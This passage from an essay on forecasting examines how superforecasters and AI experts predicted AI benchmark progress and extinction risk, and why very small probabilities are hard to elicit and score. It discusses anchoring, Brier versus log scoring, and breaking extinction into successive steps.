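Todd traces some of these errors to how test scores grow. When a benchmark is new, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who expect scores to rise by the same number of points each year will guess too low once models can solve the easier problems. Todd admits making this mistake, and also assuming in early 2025 that AI progress might return to its slower pre-2024 pace. Trend extrapolation had beaten individual forecasters in the XPT, yet many people still seem to have hesitated to project the latest AI trend forward.

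Another apparent underestimate may have come from bad data. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd reports an outcome of 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues note that LEAP had shown participants a starting value of 2% for a closely related measure, the share of working hours in which people use generative AI. A later version of the source put that value at about 4.1% in November 2024 (range 1.6% to 6.6%). If Todd's figures refer to the same measure, forecasters overestimated growth, expecting use to double when it grew by about 40%, and their forecasts were too low because the starting value was too low.

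Most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. AI has so far improved quickly on benchmarks while the world outside the AI industry has changed slowly, so superforecasters' 2022 expectations about the economy have been more accurate than their benchmark forecasts.

Superforecasters have revised their views quickly. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP participants predicted AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is comparable to credit cards, level 8 to electricity and level 10 to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The gap between the two groups halved in nine months. The public's average rose only from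 7.18 to 7.25.

### Forecasters who expected faster progress

People with more dramatic expectations also have a forecasting record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

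Their forecasts for the end of 2025 were good. Their median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research, and somewhat too high on a programming test (88% against 80.9%). They were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%) and on how much leading AI companies would earn a year ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). OpenAI also raised its rating of the danger of AI helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from medium to high, which they had given only a 30% chance.

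This track record isn't directly comparable with LEAP's or the XPT's, because the 421 forecasters were predicting only a year ahead and many answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%. Their median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. A few weeks' difference in when people answered mattered more than most differences between groups.

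Within the survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate about benchmarks than those who expected them by 2030, but chance could easily explain the difference.

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Revenue, however, grew faster than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd reports that Anthropic was then earning around $65 billion.

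### What the AI misses imply for extinction

A forecaster who underestimated AI progress on benchmarks should expect powerful AI sooner. How much this should raise their estimate of extinction risk depends on why the estimate was low. Some XPT teams gave low figures because earlier predictions of imminent AGI had failed, and the last four years have badly weakened that argument. Others gave low figures because they thought it would be very hard for anything to kill people in every remote settlement, and an AI system's score on a mathematics test is almost no evidence about that.

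LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios roughly indicate the size of the correction. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 10% under rapid progress, five times the estimate under slow progress. For 2030, the estimate was about twelve times higher under rapid progress, at 1% compared with 0.08%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so near-term estimates depend even more on speed. The median expert's overall estimate for 2100 was 5%, which would about double if that expert became certain of rapid progress.

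The correction could be larger for superforecasters. If they had all been certain of slow progress in 2022, and the speed of progress affected their estimates as much as it did those of LEAP's experts, becoming certain of rapid progress would multiply their 2.13% estimate of catastrophe by five, to about 10.7%. That is close to the 12% that AI specialists gave. But this is an extreme case, because superforecasters in 2022 were not certain of slow progress, and LEAP's rapid scenario requires AI to match or surpass the best humans at physical as well as mental tasks. The specialists also underestimated the speed of progress, so their estimates should have risen too.

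None of the resolved questions concerns whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The survey after the XPT suggested that the two sides disagreed more about the danger of AGI than about its arrival, though the result depended on how the questions defined advanced AI. The experts' better record on benchmarks is a reason to give more weight to their views on timing, but a much weaker reason to accept their estimate of extinction risk.

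Questions about how governments respond to AI would better test what divides the groups, because superforecasters seem to have expected society to notice dangers and contain them. One LEAP question was when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count, because the models were already public, but it shows that governments can act quickly. The outcome will test the groups' shared view of governments, but it won't show which group understands governments better, because both gave the same forecast.

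### Accuracy and worry

If accurate forecasters were consistently more or less worried than inaccurate ones, that would be some evidence about whose extinction estimates to trust. FRI sorted the XPT's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

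Across whole groups, accuracy was also unrelated to the level of worry about extinction. Superforecasters and experts were equally accurate, but the median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. The public was far less accurate, and its median was 5%.

The near-zero correlation makes a strong link between skill and worry unlikely but leaves room for a modest one. With 169 people, the margin of error is about 0.15 in either direction. Luck also had a large influence on individual scores, because each participant had to answer only some of the short-run questions, and that noise can make a relationship look weaker than it is. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.15 ÷ √0.3, or 0.27.

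Counting only the AI questions would not solve the problem. All four benchmark results were surprisingly high, so the best scores would mostly go to people who had expected fast progress, whether from good reasoning or simple enthusiasm. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that XPT participants agreed much more about the near future of AI than about its risks. When people with very different fears make similar short-run forecasts, the outcomes provide little evidence about whose fears are justified.

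### What will resolve in 2030

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The AI questions cover the arrival of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research, labor force participation in rich countries, and the share of the US economy from software and information services. The climate questions cover global temperature, the share of electricity from wind and solar, and figures for hydrogen and carbon capture. Others cover whether nuclear weapons will have caused significant casualties and how many international health emergencies will have killed at least 10,000 people each, which both groups put at about two. FRI will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over two or three years also forecast well over eight, and whether those people are more worried about extinction than others.

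It will also be possible to check the forecasts from the adversarial collaboration. The Forecasting Research Institute chose those questions because the answers could change people's minds about AI risk, whereas most of the XPT's short-run questions did not have that purpose.

One XPT question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (99% against 91%). The question can therefore provide strong evidence against the superforecasters but very little against the experts. It would take many such questions, all resolving negatively, to show that the experts were less accurate.

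## Can either group give meaningful answers about very small probabilities?

The gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3% means little if different wording would greatly change people's answers. When FRI reworded the question for the public, the answers changed by a factor of more than half a million.

In the XPT's public survey, 912 college graduates answered in percentages, giving medians of 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. FRI then asked the same sample again, this time listing ten events of known probability and requesting answers in the form "1 in X". The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, according to Karger in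 an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris.

The estimate for extinction had fallen 750,000-fold, from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million. Nothing suggests that these people had learned anything about extinction between the two estimates.

The lower answer isn't obviously the better one. If the risk stayed constant, a 1-in-15-million chance of extinction every 78 years would mean humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, longer than animals have existed. That chance is also about 600 times lower than the 0.004% that both XPT groups gave for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other non-human causes alone.

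FRI later tried a list of examples without the rarest ones, and several people chose the lowest number listed. Karger gave no figures for this follow-up, so it isn't clear how common this was.

### What did people mean by 1 in 15 million?

The examples may have acted as *anchors*, numbers that pull people's estimates towards them. One example was 1 in 10 million, and the two medians ended up close to it. A percentage scale can also anchor people, because someone looking for a small number between 0 and 100 will think of 1, 2 or 5 long before 0.00001.

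Karger suspects that unfamiliarity is a large part of the problem. People rarely think about events as unlikely as 1 in 10,000, so they may not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. If so, the examples gave them useful reference points, and their second set of answers was better informed than the first.

People may also have been using numbers in place of words. Karger recalls an interview in which a New York Times journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic, then said it was maybe 15%. A person who means "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" might write 15%, 1% or 1 in 15 million, depending on which numbers seem small at that moment.

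The last explanation fits the follow-up best. Someone who had learned from the examples how rare death by lightning is could still have written 1 in 15 million after the rarest examples were removed. Someone who picks the bottom of the list is ranking extinction as less likely than everything else on it. That ranking may be sincere and even correct, but the number attached to it depends on the list. Anchoring could produce the same behaviour, and "several" people may not be typical of the sample.

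FRI also added examples at the same time as it replaced percentages with "1 in X" odds. The odds format alone could affect answers, because people mostly see such odds in connection with lotteries and freak accidents. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving one group rare examples written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another group common examples written as odds (1 in 6 for rolling a six on a die).

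The format alone probably has a much smaller effect. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study from Scotland, people judged how likely avalanches were at each danger level. Average answers were lower when people were asked how many slopes or days out of 100 would have an avalanche than when they were asked for a percentage, but only in some cases. The median answer for the lowest danger level was 5, so the study provides little evidence about chances of one in a million. Still, it suggests that the examples are more likely than the format to have caused most of the 750,000-fold fall.

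### Would superforecasters and experts do the same?

FRI had not tried the new wording on either group by Karger's September 2024 interview. Both groups would probably change their answers less than the public did, because superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and many of the experts had settled on a figure before the tournament began.

But a much smaller effect could overturn the XPT's results. Suppose the new wording cut the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI by a factor of 1,000 and the specialists' by a factor of 10,000. The two groups' estimates would then be almost the same, at 0.00038% for the superforecasters and 0.0003% for the specialists.

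The only direct evidence on superforecasters comes from the review of Carlsmith's report, where their estimate for the whole argument was five times the product of their answers to its six premises. That difference is far smaller than the one found among the public, but not much smaller than the eightfold gap between the two groups on AI.

Some participants suspected that the XPT's own materials caused anchoring. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI specialists' first private median for extinction from AI was 6%, close to the most common figure on the list, but it fell to 3% by the end of the tournament. Superforecasters had the same list and started at 0.5%, so any influence on them was weak and would have raised their answers, narrowing the gap between the groups. Many specialists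 already knew the published estimates and could have anchored on them without seeing FRI's list.

One participant, who put the risk at 22%, thought the list kept answers low because others saw 10% as the alarmist position and didn't want to go beyond it. That may have happened, but it can't explain a median of 3%, because the median would have been the same if everyone who wrote 10% had written 30% instead.

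Attention to a risk could also separate the groups, even without a list. Karger and colleagues note in their 2022 design paper that people ignore very small probabilities until a question draws attention to them, and then give them too much weight. They compare this to the Heisenberg effect in physics, where measuring something disturbs it. Specialists in extinction think about the danger every working day, so they might overweight it more than superforecasters, who think about it for a few months. This could happen to anyone who took the job, but it would look just like self-selection in the data.

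### How much a score can reveal

Accuracy on past questions would be the natural way to find out who handles small probabilities better. Unfortunately, the usual score hardly notices mistakes in this range. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected Brier score (the squared error defined earlier) is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for being wrong. If the truth is 0.1% and the forecaster says 1%, the penalty is 0.009², or about 0.00008. Saying 60% when the truth is 70% adds a penalty of 0.01, which is over 120 times as large. A forecaster could be wrong by a factor of ten on a hundred such rare events and still receive a smaller total penalty than for being ten percentage points off on one close election.

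Karger and colleagues proposed replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The table compares the expected penalty for the same mistakes under each rule.

| True probability | Forecast | Cost under Brier scoring | Cost under log scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.022 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
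| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |

Log scoring makes tenfold errors comparable to ordinary ones, and it penalises an estimate that is ten times too low about twice as heavily as one that is ten times too high. The penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens is infinite. This would discourage the forecasters who gave extinction a probability of exactly zero, provided they expected to be scored.

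Even with a better scoring rule, testing very small probabilities takes many questions. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of n unrelated events, and none of them happens. If 1% is right, the probability of this result is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches about 300. The rule of three, which some XPT teams applied to nuclear war, gives the same number (3 ÷ 0.01). Rejecting a forecast of 0.1% as too high would take about 3,000 questions, and rejecting one in a million would take about three million.

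Even 300 questions might not be enough to distinguish a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 0.1%. If the true probability were 0.1% for each question, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one event, and the 1% forecast would then look reasonable.

IARPA tried to avoid questions with extreme probabilities in its tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute says many of the 38 resolved XPT questions concerned unlikely events, but several of those overlapped, so one peaceful year can settle half a dozen questions about war at once. Neither tournament's results come close to showing whether superforecasters or experts can distinguish a 0.1% probability from a 1% probability.

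### Testing people on bee stings

Researchers can get around the shortage of events by asking about risks whose frequencies are recorded but not widely known. Karger gave the example of asking someone to estimate the chance of dying from lightning or a falling fridge. Researchers can check the estimates immediately and compare different ways of asking.

Karger tried this on Rodriguez during the interview. Rodriguez first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that fatal stings were probably more common and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the answer at around 1 in 50,000, which made the first guess too low by a factor of at least 20 and the second by a factor of 1.4.

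This was only a demonstration. The lightning figure happened to lie between the first guess and the truth, so anyone who moved towards it without thinking would have improved too. If stings had really killed one person in ten million, the same shift would have made the guess worse. A proper experiment therefore needs examples on both sides of the right answer, so that researchers can tell reasoning from anchoring.

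FRI was already running a large experiment on low and moderate probabilities, led by Pavel Atanasov, who co-wrote the 2022 design paper. By September 2024 the team had forecasts from a few hundred people. Some ways of asking about unlikely events had produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger gave no numbers and did not know whether the result would hold up. It was also unclear whether people answer such questions more accurately when they think hard than when they answer quickly.

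In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with FRI, Morris (2023) described two further tests. One would check whether top forecasters contradict themselves when they judge tiny probabilities. The other would use simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true chance of each event because they set it. Morris explained that the results would matter for policy because some defenders of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller figure as the larger one.

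Stan Pinsent replied in a comment on the post that the errors are probably mostly in one direction. People hardly ever think about chances of one in 100 million, so they are more likely to write 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse. If this is right, estimates of the rarest dangers are generally too high, and treating them as even higher would make the error worse. The public's answers of 1 in 15 million are a reason not to rely on this argument, because they show that people will also go far too low with certain prompts.

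### Better ways to ask

Percentages below 1% are awkward because people have to count zeros after the decimal point. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that expected frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000, may work better for these probabilities. But it advises against comparing risks written as "1 in X" with different values of X, because some readers see the bigger number and think that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. FRI's second survey relied on such comparisons. Using the same denominator for every example would avoid this confusion, though "33 in 10 million" has other problems.

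A logarithmic scale gives each tenfold increase the same space, so 0.01% and 0.1% are as far apart as 1% and 10%. Risk communicators like such scales for small probabilities, but *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that it isn't clear whether people can use them to judge how much bigger one risk is than another. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports that experts also misread these scales, especially when they have labels like 10⁻⁴, and suggests using familiar numbers that grow by a constant factor, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625.

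The ends of the scale also affect the answers, because people who don't know what to say often choose something near the middle. On a logarithmic scale from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10 million, the midpoint is about 1 in 4,500. If the scale stops at 1 in 10,000, the midpoint is about 1 in 140. FRI's follow-up showed that some people choose the end of the scale instead. Pinsent proposed first asking for the order of magnitude (for example, whether it is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000) and then narrowing it down. This avoids showing everyone the same fixed scale, but someone still has to decide where the questions start.

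People can more easily compare extinction with known risks. Morris suggests asking whether extinction is more or less likely than, say, death by lightning, a technique borrowed from research on how people judge loudness and brightness. It would also be useful for checking answers people have already given. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a car accident is about 1 in 100, so the superforecasters' median makes human extinction by 2100 about as likely as a random American dying that way. The experts' median makes extinction six times as likely. Some participants might accept the comparison, while others might realise they had meant something else.

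Respondents could also answer in words instead of numbers. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* cites research on flu vaccination in which a verbal scale predicted what people did better than a percentage scale. But "very unlikely" means different things to different people, a problem that numerical forecasts were supposed to solve.

### Breaking extinction into steps

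*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* surveys techniques ranging from opinion polls to fault trees, engineering diagrams that show which combinations of smaller failures would cause a large one. The conditional trees in the 2022 design paper break a risk into successive steps, much as Carlsmith's six premises do. Forecasters can then give most steps a probability between 10% and 90%, a range in which superforecasters have a track record.

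Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Morris's post, applied this to the XPT's definitions. For fewer than 5,000 people to survive, 99.99994% of humanity would have to be lost. Grilo suspects that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive. FRI could ask about several levels between catastrophe and extinction.

Suppose forecasters estimated the chance of each of four steps: from a tenth of humanity dead to 90%, then to 99%, then to 99.99%, and finally to fewer than 5,000 survivors. Someone who gives each step a 30% chance thinks that 0.8% of catastrophes end in extinction, while 50% at each step gives 6%, nearly eight times as much. The difference between 30% and 50% is an ordinary disagreement that the teams could discuss step by step, but without the steps they would see only a puzzling eightfold gap.

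Breaking a risk into steps and multiplying their probabilities can also create errors. People who have no idea about a step tend to say something near 50%, so the result depends on the number of steps rather than on the danger. Six steps at 50% give about 1.6%, and ten give about 0.1%. There is no general reason to prefer the multiplied figure to a direct estimate, or the reverse, but if the two differ greatly, at least one is wrong.

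Consistency checks are valuable for extinction forecasts because they don't require outcomes. Karger and colleagues recommend looking for people whose probability of war in the next three years is lower than the sum of their probabilities for each year. The XPT's superforecasters were inconsistent in the other direction: their medians for particular causes of extinction added up to less than half of their median for all causes. Consistency is a weak test, though, because someone whose estimates are all ten times too high can still be almost perfectly consistent.

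The design paper's other suggestion was to reverse the question. Organisers would fix a probability, such as 1%, and ask forecasters for the number of deaths that has a 1% chance of being exceeded. Forecasters would not have to estimate a tiny probability, but they would still have to judge the worst 1% of futures. An answer of 500 million deaths also wouldn't show how far below 1% the probability of extinction is.

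### A tenfold gap without a disagreement

Two groups with the same beliefs could give very different median forecasts because their members habitually use different numbers for "very unlikely". For example, 100 experts and 100 superforecasters might all consider some cause of extinction very unlikely and have no more exact belief than that. Some write 1%, the smallest whole percentage above zero, and others write 0.1%. If 51 of the experts and 49 of the superforecasters write 1%, the experts' median is 1% and the superforecasters' is 0.1%. The medians differ tenfold because two more experts than superforecasters chose 1%, although the averages are nearly identical (0.56% and 0.54%).

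Actual answers are more spread out, so it would take a larger difference in habits to produce a real gap. Such a difference could have several causes. Superforecasters learn from tournament scoring to go close to zero when nothing seems to be happening. Karger and colleagues also worried that policymakers might ignore any risk below a threshold such as 1%, which would tempt people who fear the risk to keep their forecasts above it. They wanted forecasters to report what they believe and leave the extra caution to policymakers.

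If experts won't give probabilities below a fairly high floor but superforecasters will, the ratio of expert to superforecaster forecasts should grow as the probabilities shrink. It often did in the XPT. For extinction from AI, the ratio rose from 8 for 2100 to 200 for 2030. For engineered pathogens, it rose from 4 for a catastrophe to 100 for extinction, for which the seven biorisk experts' median was exactly 1%.

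However, real disagreement would produce much the same pattern, because small differences at each step compound as the number of steps grows. The experts also went well below 1% when they saw reason to, giving 0.02% for extinction from AI by 2030 and 0.004% for extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes. A simple floor at 1% therefore can't explain the gap on AI, though it might explain much of the gap on engineered pathogens.

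Researchers could measure these habits directly with the bee-sting method, by asking both groups about 30 obscure causes of death before asking about extinction, without letting them look anything up. If the AI specialists' answers were typically four times too high and the superforecasters' were about right, dividing the specialists' 3% by four would give 0.75%, only twice the superforecasters' figure. If both groups were equally accurate on the known risks, the habit explanation would be much less convincing.

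This correction assumes that people treat an unprecedented event the way they treat a rare but familiar one. Karger suggests moving from familiar to unprecedented events gradually, for example by asking for the chance that a random person will die by lightning 50 years from now. Forecasters can still use the historical frequency of lightning deaths, but they also have to judge how technology will change it.
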